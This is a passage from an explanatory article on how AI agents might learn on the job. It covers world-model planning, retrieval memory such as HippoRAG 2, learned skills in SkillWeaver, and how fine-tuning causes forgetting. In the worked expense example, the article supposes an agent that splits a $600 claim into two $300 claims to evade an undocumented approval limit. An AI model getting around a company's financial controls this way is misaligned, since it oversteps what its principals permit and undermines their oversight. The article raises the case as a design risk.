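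Gu and colleagues compared the method with tree search and with a "reactive" agent, which acts without simulating anything. They could run tree search only on VisualWebArena, which consists of private copies of three websites that researchers can reset. They also trained a small model, Dreamer-7B, to make the predictions in place of GPT-4o.

| Method | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
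|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| Tree search | 26.2% | Not feasible | Not feasible |
| WebDreamer with GPT-4o | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| WebDreamer with Dreamer-7B | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |

Simulation helped on all three tests, but the samples were small. The gain on Mind2Web-Live was five tasks, which could easily be luck. The gain of 11 tasks on Online-Mind2Web is more convincing, especially since the other two tests also showed gains.

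WebDreamer took between two and three times as long as the reactive agent on VisualWebArena. On the shopping site, for example, the average task took 88 seconds without simulation and 179 with it. Tree search, which tries actions out instead of predicting their results, took 786 seconds, over four times as long as WebDreamer.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from simulation or just from having GPT-4o reconsider its options. When they removed the simulation and had the model score the actions directly, most of the gain disappeared.

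WebDreamer did best when it simulated one step ahead, and its advantage shrank at two and three steps. The model tended to generate convenient next actions that the predicted page wouldn't have offered, so every option began to look promising.

In the part of the study closest to NeoCognition's plan, Gu and colleagues trained Dreamer-7B further on 25,000 interactions from each of the three VisualWebArena sites, roughly as an agent might specialize in one workplace. Its overall success rate rose from 21.9% to 23.2%, or about three more tasks out of 233. The specialized models matched GPT-4o's overall rate, beating it on one site, tying on another and doing worse on the third, although the paper describes them as surpassing it.

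### What later studies found

Since 2024, researchers have built many more world models for screens. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes models that predict the next screen as text, a sketch, an image or the code that would draw it. *SeerGuard* (2026) mentions WebWorld, a simulator trained on more than a million web interactions. According to *Computer-Using World Model* (2026), an agent benefits more from knowing that a menu will open than from an accurate picture of the menu. Such predictions also stop agents from repeating unproductive actions.

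Two studies from late 2026 cast doubt on how much the predictions themselves contribute. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) adapted WebDreamer to 360 desktop tasks in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, running it on Qwen3-VL-32B, a newer model with public weights. With up to 50 actions per task, the agent succeeded 47.4% of the time when it chose among three proposals without simulation and 47.0% when WebDreamer's one-step predictions were added.

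They then replaced the predictions with perfect ones. The software saved the computer's state, carried out each proposed action, took a screenshot and restored the saved state. Showing the agent these real screens two steps ahead raised its success rate to 50.6%. Giving it a written tutorial for the task instead raised the rate to 57.4%, and adding the real screens to the tutorial brought no significant improvement.

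The agent often couldn't use the future screens it saw. In a review of 2,116 failures, the most common problem was that it misjudged whether the task was finished. It also repeated actions that the future screens showed to be useless. All the models in this study came from one family, so a stronger model might make better use of foresight. Still, *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports a similar weakness in agents for which calling a simulator is optional. They seldom called it and often misused the results, and more capable models called it even less often.

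Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, propose measuring a world model by its "decision value":

decision value = performance with predictions − performance of an equally well-trained evaluator without them

Their evaluator learned from about 26,000 examples to score a phone agent's possible actions directly. They trained a second version on the same examples but also showed it the predicted next screens. The two versions ranked correct actions above incorrect ones almost equally well, differing by less than 0.001 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In full tasks on Android phones, the direct evaluator raised three agents' success rates by 6 to 16 percentage points and beat systems that relied on simulation. Simulation did better in one comparison on simple web tasks, by 38.9% to 32.0%.

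These results weaken the case for a separate prediction step more than the case for learning a workplace. A tutorial and an evaluator trained on thousands of correct choices both provide knowledge about what actions lead to. An agent new to a company may have neither, so the practical question for NeoCognition is where that knowledge would come from. One way to get it is to predict outcomes and check them.

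*The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) describes a more basic problem, which is that the same action on identical screens can lead to different outcomes. Pressing "paste", for example, produces whatever the user last copied, which the screen may not show. The study built 800 pairs of situations in Android apps with the same screen and the same next action but different correct outcomes. Two world models given only the current screen never predicted both outcomes in a pair correctly. Adding a small model that inferred the hidden facts from the agent's history raised the share of pairs predicted correctly to about 80%. Supplying the whole history instead helped much less, except with the clipboard. An agent therefore needs to identify and keep the facts that affect what happens next.

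### An expense claim with an undocumented limit

Business software can make changes that an agent doesn't see. For *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) built a mock company in ServiceNow, a widely used program for managing IT departments and other services. It has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, which are automatic procedures that one change can set off. For example, giving an employee too many pieces of equipment lowers that person's security clearance, which makes the system take away equipment already assigned. The agent sees only a message that its assignment succeeded.

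In 50 long tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the stated goal 32% of the time, but only 4% of the time without breaking a constraint. When the researchers showed it a log of every change in the database, these figures rose to 58% and 30%. None of the models could reliably predict the changes in advance. The experiment shows that hidden rules can do harm and that seeing consequences helps. But the models, which were from late 2025, had no chance to learn the system first, so the experiment doesn't test whether experience would close the gap.

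An invented expense system shows what experience could add. In it, a company's written policy lets employees claim up to $1,000 per trip. Years ago, finance set the software to hold any claim above $500 unless a department head had approved it in advance, and nobody wrote this down. Held claims take 14 days to pay, and others take two. An agent has to file a $600 claim.

**A search over documents** finds the written policy. The agent concludes that $600 is allowed and submits the claim, but the system holds it. A better search would help only if someone had mentioned the limit in writing, perhaps in an old email.

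**A list of rules** works well once someone adds "get approval for claims above $500". The agent can follow the rule exactly, and an auditor can read it. The agent might write a rule itself after its first held claim, but it couldn't learn much from a single failure. The limit could be anywhere below $600, or the system might have held the claim because of a missing receipt.

**A predictive model** can use the company's records. Suppose that finance held 18 of 20 past claims between $500 and $1,000 that had no advance approval, 2 of 20 that had it, and 5% of smaller claims. Getting approval takes a day. The agent can now compare its options:

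| Action | Chance of a hold | Expected time until payment |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the $600 claim now | 90% | 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 2 = 12.8 days |
| Get approval, then submit | 10% | 1 + 0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.2 days |
| Split it into two claims of $300 | 5% for each | 0.05 × 14 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.6 days for each |

The model lets the agent avoid the delay even though no one told it about the limit. But if its value function counts only speed, the agent will split the claim and evade a financial control. The model predicts what the system will accept, which can differ from what the company permits, so someone has to build the company's rules into the scores.

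The records could also mislead the agent. Perhaps careful employees tend both to seek approval and to attach every receipt, and the receipts, not the approval, prevent holds. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Oh distinguishes between predicting from what one sees and predicting what would happen if one acted. Planning needs the second kind of prediction, but old records often support only the first.

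None of this requires a specially trained neural network. A good language model with access to the records could do the same calculations, and the agent could save the result as a note.

### How predictions go wrong

An agent's knowledge can become outdated. Suppose finance raises the limit to $750. An agent that always gets approval first won't learn this from its own claims, because none of them test the old limit. Even if it sees three colleagues' $600 claims go through without approval, its count becomes 18 holds out of 23, so it still predicts a 78% chance of a hold. Giving recent cases more weight would help it adapt, but it might then forget old rules that still apply. Websites also change quickly, as the outdated tasks in Mind2Web showed.

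If an event hasn't happened in n independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 trouble-free claims, the chance of trouble on the next one could still be about 1%. Some events also happen only at certain times of year. An agent that starts work in January may learn nothing about closing the accounts at year-end until it makes a mistake doing so in December.

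Errors accumulate when a model builds each prediction on the last. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, trained small language models to predict the next state in text-based environments. In ALFWorld, a simulated household with fixed rules, their model based on Qwen2.5-7B predicted the next state correctly 99.9% of the time. In WebShop, a simulated online shop with varied search results, it was right 79% of the time. If errors were independent, the WebShop model would have about a 31% chance of predicting five steps in a row correctly.

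The researchers also had agents complete tasks inside the model, then replayed their actions in the original environment. In ALFWorld, the replayed attempts succeeded 96% as often as attempts made there directly, but in WebShop the figure was only 67%. An expense system with fixed rules is probably more like ALFWorld, while the people who approve the claims are more like WebShop. Short predictions can still be useful, and Li and colleagues found that agents benefited from checking a high-stakes action in the model before taking it.

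A department head may refuse a claim because of a private plan to cancel the project. No screen or log records that plan, so more data of the same kind won't reveal it. The agent may do better to ask. People also respond to what the agent does. If finance notices that the agent keeps getting $300 claims approved, it may lower the limit, and the agent's model will then be wrong.

### The Business World Model proposal

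Pang and Sayama, both at Binghamton University, want to apply planning by prediction to a whole business. Pang also belongs to AUTOBUS Lab, a New York company. Their model uses the same formula, P(s′ | s, a), and lists the actions the business can take in each state. The state consists of things such as customers, products and subscriptions, and the relationships among them.

A manager types a goal in ordinary language. Language models turn it into a precise specification and choose from the prediction models the company has registered. A conventional program then does all the calculations. It tries every permitted combination of actions, reruns the affected predictions, discards combinations that miss the target or cost too much, and recommends the one that loses the least revenue. The same inputs always give the same answer, which makes the system easier to audit than a language model that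 estimates the figures itself.

Pang and Sayama tried the system on data from 965,991 subscriptions to a digital service. The goal was to cut the cancellation rate among the most frequent users by at least 0.1 percentage points without losing more than $20,000 a month in revenue. The only available action was a discount, at five levels from 5% to 25%. The system recommended 10% and showed that 15% would also work but cost more.

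The paper calls this recommendation correct, but the only check was the system's own prediction model, a simple statistical formula with four inputs, including price. The study didn't offer the discount to real subscribers. If people on cheaper plans stay longer for other reasons, a discount might not make anyone stay. The expense agent could be misled in the same way if it assumes that a pattern it has observed will hold when it acts.

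The design also leaves out the learning that NeoCognition promises. People have to enter every action, prediction model and business rule into a database before the system can use it. An undocumented spending limit would be missing until someone found and entered it. Even then, the system would only report the rule to its planner, because the current design doesn't enforce business rules.

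## Learning stored outside the model

An agent that discovered the hidden expense limit would need somewhere to store what it learned. In AI Engineer's transcript, Su defines continual learning as "adaptive compression of experience into reusable structures for future behavior". He finds the term confusing because people use it for many different methods, and he intends his definition to cover most of them. Each of the definition's four parts leaves the designer a choice.

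| Part | Options Su lists | In the expense example |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Past episodes, facts, procedures, feedback from people or the environment | Finance held a $600 claim that had no advance approval |
| Compression | Turning experience into vectors, indexing it in a symbolic structure, training it into the weights | The agent reduces two weeks of messages to one sentence |
| Reusable structure | Weights, vectors, graphs, skills, world models | A line in a file of rules |
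| Future behaviour | Recalling facts, predicting outcomes, planning, controlling actions, rating possible states | The agent checks the file before it submits a claim |

"Adaptive" means that what an agent has already learned affects how it compresses new experience. If finance later holds a $520 claim, the agent should narrow the range in its existing note instead of writing a second one.

The definition is broad enough to include both a sentence in a file and the retraining of a whole model. It also gives no way of telling whether the learning worked. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, propose a test. They compare an agent that keeps its memory with an otherwise identical agent whose memory the tester has wiped:

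benefit of memory = performance with memory − performance after a reset

By this standard, an agent that can recall every past claim but makes the same decisions as before has learned nothing useful. Stored memories can also make an agent's decisions worse.

In nonparametric learning, the model's weights stay fixed and the agent stores what it learns in notes, graphs or programs. People can read these records, correct them and delete them one at a time, which is much harder to do with weights.

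### Notes and retrieval

The simplest memory is a file of notes that the agent reads at the start of every task. This works until the file no longer fits in the model's context, or until the model fails to use the one relevant line among hundreds.

The usual next step is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a large store and gives the model only the most relevant passages. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It converts the question the same way, and the software copies the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's vector into the model's context.

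The store can hold the agent's own past work as well as company documents. Li, Chen and colleagues distinguish memories of what happened, what is known and how to act. For the expense agent, these might be the full record of the March claim that finance held, the fact that finance holds claims above $500, and the instruction to ask the department head first. The full record preserves details that may matter later, such as a missing receipt. But it is long, and the agent has to judge whether the old case resembles the new one. The instruction is quick to follow but omits the circumstances in which it worked.

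Su's idea that experts can tell which context a problem needs suggests a weakness in relying on retrieval alone. Suppose the spending limit is recorded only in an old email headed "Q3 cost control". An agent filing an expense claim for a train ticket to Leeds has no reason to search for that email without some other sign that a limit exists.

Even an agent that finds the email may fail to use it. According to Li, Chen and colleagues, a memory helps only if the record survives, the agent finds it, the agent uses it, and using it improves the result. They suggest that the least reliable of these steps limits the whole process, so better search helps little if the agent doesn't use what it finds.

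### HippoRAG 2: a graph of facts

Ordinary RAG also struggles when an answer is spread over several documents, because it compares each passage with the question separately. Su's group at Ohio State tackled this problem in 2024 with HippoRAG, which Gu co-wrote. It is named after the hippocampus, a brain region that helps form memories. *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu et al., 2025) describes an improved version, HippoRAG 2, and presents it as a step towards continual learning without changes to the model's weights.

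One test question asks which county Erik Hort was born in. A passage about Hort, an American soccer player, says he was born in Montebello, New York. A separate passage places Montebello in Rockland County but doesn't mention Hort. The strongest ordinary search method in the study, NV-Embed-v2, found the passage about Hort. Its next two results were about Horton Park, an arboretum in Minnesota, and the English county of Hertfordshire.

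HippoRAG 2 prepares its documents before anyone asks a question:

1. A language model extracts facts from each passage as "triples" of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Erik Hort, born in, Montebello).
2. The software makes each subject and object a node in a graph and links the two.
3. It also links phrases with very similar vectors, so that different names for the same thing are connected.
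4. It adds a node for each passage and links it to every phrase extracted from that passage.

When a question arrives, the system searches the graph:

1. The embedding model picks the five triples closest to the question.
2. A language model discards the irrelevant ones. For the Hort question, it kept two triples about his birthplace and dropped those about his nationality, birth date and profession.
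3. Up to five phrases from the remaining triples become starting points. Every passage is a starting point too, but with a much smaller weight, which depends on its similarity to the question.
4. An algorithm called personalized PageRank spreads relevance from the starting points along the links.
5. A language model reads the passages with the highest scores and answers the question.

If the language model discards all five triples, the system falls back on ordinary search.

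PageRank became famous as Google's method of ranking web pages by the links between them. The personalized version favours nodes close to chosen starting points. It repeats this calculation for every node until the shares of relevance stop changing:

new share = (1 − d) × starting share + d × Σ (neighbour's share ÷ neighbour's number of links)

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues set d to 0.5, so in each round half of the relevance returns to the starting points and half flows along the links.

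A simplified version of the Hort graph has four phrases and three passages. The phrase "Erik Hort" links to "Montebello", which links to "Rockland County". The passage about Hort links to "Erik Hort" and "Montebello", and the passage about Montebello links to "Montebello" and "Rockland County". The passage about Horton Park links only to "Saint Paul". The phrases "Erik Hort" and "Montebello" each start with a weight of 1. The passages about Hort, Horton Park and Montebello start with 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. Dividing each weight by the total of 2.10 gives the starting shares.

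| Node | Starting share | After one round | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase "Erik Hort" | 47.6% | 30.4% | 32.2% |
| Phrase "Montebello" | 47.6% | 36.5% | 38.8% |
| Phrase "Rockland County" | 0% | 6.2% | 6.6% |
| Phrase "Saint Paul" | 0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Passage about Hort | 2.4% | 19.0% | 14.1% |
| Passage about Montebello | 1.0% | 6.4% | 7.0% |
| Passage about Horton Park | 1.4% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

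In the first round, the Montebello passage keeps half of its starting share, or 0.48%. The phrase "Montebello" has a 47.62% share and four links, so a quarter of that share goes towards the passage. Half of that quarter, 5.95%, is added to the 0.48%, giving the passage a new share of 6.43%. The passage starts behind Horton Park because its wording is less like the question, but it finishes with about seven times Horton Park's share.

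The real run was less tidy, with Horton Park second and Montebello third, but the answer was still among the five passages returned. The full graph for that set of questions had about 97,000 nodes and 1.4 million links, and four-fifths of the links joined phrases that the software treated as synonyms. Some of those links may have passed relevance to the wrong nodes.

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested the system on seven sets of questions, using the open model Llama-3.3-70B to write the answers. They scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 100.

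| Question set | What the questions require | NV-Embed-v2 | HippoRAG | HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | One fact | 61.9 | 55.3 | 63.3 |
| PopQA | One fact | 55.7 | 55.9 | 56.2 |
| MuSiQue | Facts from several passages | 45.7 | 35.1 | 48.6 |
| 2Wiki | Facts from several passages | 61.5 | 71.8 | 71.0 |
| HotpotQA | Facts from several passages | 75.3 | 63.5 | 75.5 |
| LV-Eval | Facts from several passages | 9.8 | 8.4 | 12.9 |
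| NarrativeQA | Understanding a long story | 25.7 | 16.3 | 25.9 |

Averaged over all the questions, the model scored 38.4 without retrieval, 57.0 with NV-Embed-v2 and 59.8 with HippoRAG 2. Several memory systems did worse than ordinary search despite being more elaborate, including the original HippoRAG at 53.1 and Microsoft's GraphRAG, which summarizes groups of related facts, at 49.6.

The paper's headline gain of about seven points on questions that need several passages is for finding those passages. The share of needed passages among the top five results rose from 80.2% to 87.1%, averaged over three question sets. The answers improved by about four points over the four sets in the table, and more than half of that gain came from 2Wiki, where the original HippoRAG scored slightly higher than the new version.

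The researchers also examined 100 questions for which HippoRAG 2 missed at least one needed passage. In 26 cases, no phrase from the needed passages remained after the language model discarded triples. In half the cases, the starting points were reasonably good, but the spreading step still ranked the wrong passages too high.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to build the graph from 11,656 passages for less than $2. At that price, a company could add its new documents every night. If its records mentioned the spending limit anywhere, the graph might connect a train ticket to that limit through the phrase "travel claim".

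But these tests provide little evidence about learning on the job. The researchers loaded all the passages before asking the first question, and the passages were texts such as Wikipedia articles and stories, not records of an agent's work. The system also had no way to learn from its mistakes, because a wrong answer left the graph unchanged.

### SkillWeaver: programs an agent writes for itself

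Su and Gu also worked on *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), a method for storing procedures. A web agent explores a site before receiving any tasks there and turns what it learns into short Python programs that operate the browser. Other agents can then use those programs as ready-made actions.

The agent built its library by repeating four steps:

1. A language model studied the site and proposed a useful skill that the library lacked. The skill might be completing a procedure, reaching a certain page or extracting information.
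2. The agent practised the skill. A language model judged from the screenshots, the actions and the site's responses whether it had succeeded.
3. After a success, a language model rewrote the actions as a general program. A search for one particular pill became a program that accepts any imprint, colour and shape.
4. The agent tested the program, with invented inputs where necessary, and corrected errors.

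Each program has a log of earlier runs. The log for the pill program, which was written for Drugs.com, records that an early version failed because it found several matches for the "Search" button. A later version identifies the button more precisely. A new employee learns similar details by using unfamiliar software.

The agent ran 160 rounds of practice or testing on each site, using GPT-4o. In later rounds it began to combine programs. For example, one skill for filtering search results called an earlier program to close a pop-up and two others to narrow the results. Programs take up little space, whereas a full recording of an average Mind2Web task of about seven actions takes up roughly 0.3 gigabytes.

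| Test | Model running the agent | Success without skills | Success with skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, 812 tasks on private copies of websites | GPT-4o | 22.6% | 29.8% |
| WebArena | GPT-4o-mini | 9.2% | 14.1% |
| Four live websites, 57 tasks | GPT-4o | 40.2% | 56.2% |

GPT-4o-mini used the library that GPT-4o had built and completed more tasks without any training of its own. The paper gives the relative gain as 54.3% in some places and 45% in another, while the averages in the table imply about 53%. A software vendor could similarly pay for an expensive agent to explore its product once, then use cheaper agents for the daily work. But GPT-4o-mini with the skills still completed far fewer tasks than GPT-4o without them.

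With skills, the agent completed about nine more of the 57 tasks on live websites, and five of those were on the drug site. Skills brought no gain on a car website. In four of that site's nine tasks, they helped the agent reach the right place, but it then failed at final steps that required it to interpret what it saw.

Other failures came from misusing the library. Asked to save a hamburger recipe, the agent overlooked a program that would have found one. When it looked for chocolate chip cookies without nuts, it chose the right program but typed "chocolate chip, -nuts", and the site returned nothing. The library already had the right program in both cases, so a larger library wouldn't have helped.

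SkillWeaver came fairly close to matching the manual customization that NeoCognition wants to replace, but did not surpass it overall. SteP, which uses workflows written by human experts, scored 33.0% on WebArena, though SkillWeaver did better on two of the five sites. Programs that people had already written for the sites also worked better than the agent's own on GitLab and the map site, which support such programs well.

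An agent also needs somewhere safe to practise. In the live tests, Zheng and colleagues checked every action by hand before it ran. For exploration, they instructed the agent to avoid creating accounts or contacting people. A payroll agent would need a test copy of the software to practise on.

SkillWeaver comes closer than HippoRAG 2 to learning from experience, because the agent tries things and keeps what works. But all the practice took place before the test, so the agent was more like an employee who has taken a training course than one who improves through months of work.

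### QUEST: memory within one task

Some memories are meant to last only until a task is finished. The condensed record that QUEST, the web research agent from Su's group, keeps during a long search is an example. Xie and colleagues designed its three headings to separate what the agent knows from what it still has to check:

- A trusted entry is a fact that the agent has already checked against a source. It can reuse the fact without looking again.
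- An untrusted entry is a claim that other sources contradict, with the reason for doubting it.
- An uncertain entry is a claim with partial support, with a page to visit or a search to repeat.

Suppose the agent is trying to find out when a museum opened. The museum's own history gives 1911, a travel blog gives 1921, and a newspaper archive might settle which architect designed the building. A plain summary might keep both dates without explaining why they differ. QUEST's record would mark 1911 as trusted, note why 1921 is doubtful, and list the archive as the next page to open.

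The labels depend on how accurately the agent checks its sources. If it misreads a source and marks the claim as trusted, it has little reason to check that claim again. Xie and colleagues also trained QUEST to produce such records, so the method combines notes stored outside the model with changes to its weights.

It is hard to tell how much the record contributes to QUEST's results. The largest model scored 64.6% on BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure information, but it did so using a simpler "discard-all" strategy instead of the three-part memory. The score is therefore evidence only for the model's training.

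An office agent could use the same labels for lessons it keeps for months. It might mark "Finance holds claims above $500" as uncertain after one held claim and as trusted after several. QUEST doesn't attempt this. Over that time, a recorded fact can also stop being true before the agent needs it.

### When stored experience helps and when it hurts

Memory has produced large gains in some settings. Li, Chen and colleagues cite Agent Workflow Memory, which extracts routines from successful web tasks and gives them to the agent for later tasks. It raised success rates by 24.6% on Mind2Web and 51.1% on WebArena, relative to the same agent without it. They also cite Voyager, a Minecraft agent that saved working programs as skills and discovered 3.3 times as many items as agents built with earlier methods.

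Their own experiment shows how a benefit can turn into harm. They gave a mid-sized open model Mem0, a popular memory system that extracts facts from conversations. They asked the model the same 50 questions after it had processed different numbers of training dialogues, and compared each score with its score after a reset.

| Training dialogues processed | Benefit of memory |
|---|---|
| 64 | +7.1 points |
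| 128 | −10.4 points |
| 256 | −13.9 points |

The agent's memory held fewer than 4,000 tokens and the limit was about 8,000, so it hadn't run out of space. Tidying the memory at regular intervals cut its size by about half, but the final effect was still negative. When the researchers included a second set of runs, the early gain shrank to 3.2 points, while the later losses remained above 10. They tested one memory system and one model on a small set of questions, so the exact figures may not carry over to other agents. Still, a company that tested such an agent only in its first weeks could conclude that memory helped and miss the later harm.

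This can happen when an agent saves a wrong lesson. For example, it may succeed by luck and save what it did as a rule. SkillWeaver uses a language model to judge which attempts succeeded, and Xue and colleagues found that such graders make mistakes. Some skills in a library built this way will probably come from failed attempts.

Lessons can also get worse as an agent rewrites them. The survey cites work by Zhang, Lin and others in which repeated rewriting by a language model made memories more useful at first, then less useful. Keeping the original records sometimes worked as well as condensing them. Each rewrite may drop a condition, so that "finance held this claim, which also lacked a receipt" becomes "finance holds claims above $500". If the agent keeps a link from the rule to the original case, it can check the rule against that case.

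Clutter can hide useful records even when every record is correct. A search returns a limited number of results, so new records can push a useful one too far down the ranking for the agent to see it. Reading more of the store can help. In another of the survey's experiments, the researchers let a model read 2,048 tokens of past conversation instead of 512. Its score rose by 3.8 points when the store held the whole history but by only 0.9 when it held an eighth of it. An agent may therefore need to read more for each task as its memory grows, which costs money.

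Skills go out of date when the software or the rules change. A program that clicks a certain button stops working when the vendor moves the button, which is easy to notice. A changed rule can be harder to detect, because an agent that still follows the old one may never see an error. The survey also cites research by Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar in which models could state that a fact had changed but still gave answers based on the old fact. Records that include a date, a source and the conditions under which a rule applies give the agent a better chance of noticing a change and help people find entries that someone has planted or altered.

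In several benchmarks cited in the survey, special memory and skill systems helped only in some cases. Sometimes an agent did as well or better when its earlier work simply stayed in its context. Skills improved results more reliably on tasks with a clear procedure than on open-ended ones, so payroll and expense claims look more promising than planning a research project.

Su's group has also worked on testing such systems. AgentCL, a 2026 benchmark by Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and others including Su, tests an agent on its first attempt at a task, again with its memory frozen, and then on tasks it hasn't seen. According to Li, Chen and colleagues, this distinguishes between acquiring a lesson, reusing it and applying it to something new. The benchmark partly answers Su's question of how to measure expertise.

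Memory also has to repay the cost of building it:

average cost per task = (cost of building + cost of upkeep) ÷ number of tasks + cost of using the memory once

If an agent spends $80 practising on a payroll program and the resulting skills save 20 cents per task, the practice pays for itself after 400 tasks, ignoring upkeep. An employer with 50 such tasks a month would recover the cost in eight months, but would never recover it if the vendor's redesigns made the skills obsolete every six months. If 2,000 such employers shared the skills, they would together recover the cost within a day.

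That favours NeoCognition's plan to sell through software vendors, at least for skills that concern the product itself. An employer's private rules are different, because the cost of learning them is spread over only that employer's tasks. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest keeping fast-changing experience in external records and training a model's weights only on lessons that are stable and often needed.

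## Learning by changing the model's weights

A model uses its weights in every decision, so it doesn't have to search for a lesson trained into them, as it would for a note. But the weights also support the model's other abilities, so training in a new lesson can damage those abilities.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Training changes each weight slightly, in the direction that reduces an error, and repeats this thousands of times:

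new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error

The slope measures how fast the error would grow if that weight increased. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer supplies examples of good answers, and the error is −log(probability the model gives to the example). The error is 2.3 if the model gives the right expense code a probability of 10%, and 0.1 if it gives it 90%.

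In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and a reward scores them. GRPO, a widely used version, has the model try the same task several times and compares the attempts:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose an agent files the same practice claim eight times and succeeds twice. Each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all eight attempts have the same result, the agent learns nothing from them because there is no difference to compare.

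Developers usually do both kinds of training before they release a model, then leave the weights alone. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan et al., 2026) gives some of the reasons. Each round of collecting attempts, processing them and training takes a lot of time and computing, so it can cover only a limited range of tasks. Records of real use are also a poor fit for reinforcement learning, because a customer normally has an agent do each task once, which leaves no group of attempts to compare. Every update also produces a slightly different model, which needs testing again.

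### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. It can happen even in a model with two weights. Suppose the model predicts how many days finance takes to pay a travel claim. It uses the first weight for every trip and adds the second for overseas trips. Finance takes ten days to pay overseas claims and two to pay domestic ones.

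| Training so far | First weight | Second weight | Domestic prediction | Overseas prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseas claims only | 5 | 5 | 5 days | 10 days |
| Then domestic claims only | 2 | 5 | 2 days | 7 days |
| Both kinds together | 2 | 8 | 2 days | 10 days |

Training on the domestic claims changed a weight that the overseas prediction also depended on, and no domestic example could reveal the resulting error. The last row shows that the model could learn both kinds of claim, so it forgot the overseas one because this training included only domestic claims.

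Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, ran a similar experiment on a small neural network. They trained it to tell odd digits from even ones and to recognize pictures of clothing, then continued training on the digits alone. The network answered with a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for a picture of an even one. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to match one arbitrarily chosen correct label, which might be 0 for a picture of a 4. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct answer, so the network could keep giving the correct answers it already tended to give. Both methods taught the digit task, but the network's ability to recognize clothing declined more slowly with reinforcement learning.

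The researchers could predict the loss from how far the network's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones. They measured the distance between the two sets of probabilities, P and Q, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL divergence = Σ P(answer) × log(P(answer) ÷ Q(answer)), summed over the possible answers

This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in language models. When the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the network's original outputs, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's usual advantage therefore came from staying close to the original model.

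Updating a model's weights lets it learn new skills but can erode old ones. This conflict is behind Su's question about how an agent can stay reliable while it keeps changing. In AI Engineer's transcript, he cites people as proof that one system can have both reliability and plasticity, the capacity to change. An agent at work would need to keep nearly all of its existing skills through each update. If each daily update preserved 99% of an old skill, about 8% would remain after 250 working days. At 99.9%, 78% would remain.

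### Four remedies

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training, as in the last row of the table. It works, but the collection of old examples grows with the agent's experience, and a company that adapts someone else's model rarely has the original training data. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a less demanding version that replays the model's own most confident answers to old questions. With a replay budget of 1%, later training lowered the model's scores on earlier tasks by an average of 2.3 points, a drop 46% smaller than with ordinary replay.

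Another remedy freezes the original weights and trains a small added module, often called an adapter. The best-known kind is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two narrow tables of numbers to a large one:

adapted weights = original weights + B × A

For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, B might have 16 columns and A 16 rows, for a total of about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original table. A developer can recover the old model exactly by removing the adapter. But the adapter affects every input while it is in place, so the model can still forget what it learned earlier.

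Sparse updates change only the weights most specific to the new material. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a model that has a million memory slots but uses only a few for each token. They identified the slots that the model used heavily for a new fact but rarely for ordinary text, and trained about 500 of them at a time. Luke Zettlemoyer is on NeoCognition's list of angel investors and advisors, but this work was done at Meta.

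The model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another. Its score on a separate set of general questions then fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates. Lin and colleagues found that the sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the others.

A later test was less favourable. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added memory slots to a small existing model and trained it on medical exam questions.

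| Method | Medical exam (new task) | General trivia (old ability) | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Sparse updates | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Sparse updates protected the model's old abilities but taught it only about half as much. The model had only half a billion weights, and the researchers describe the study as work in progress, so the result may not hold for larger models.

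In the fourth remedy, the model learns from its own outputs, which keeps it close to its old behaviour. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher gets a question and an expert's answer, while the student gets only the question. The student writes a response, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42% of the problems alone and all of them when given the expert's answer, so the teacher's probabilities were a useful training target.

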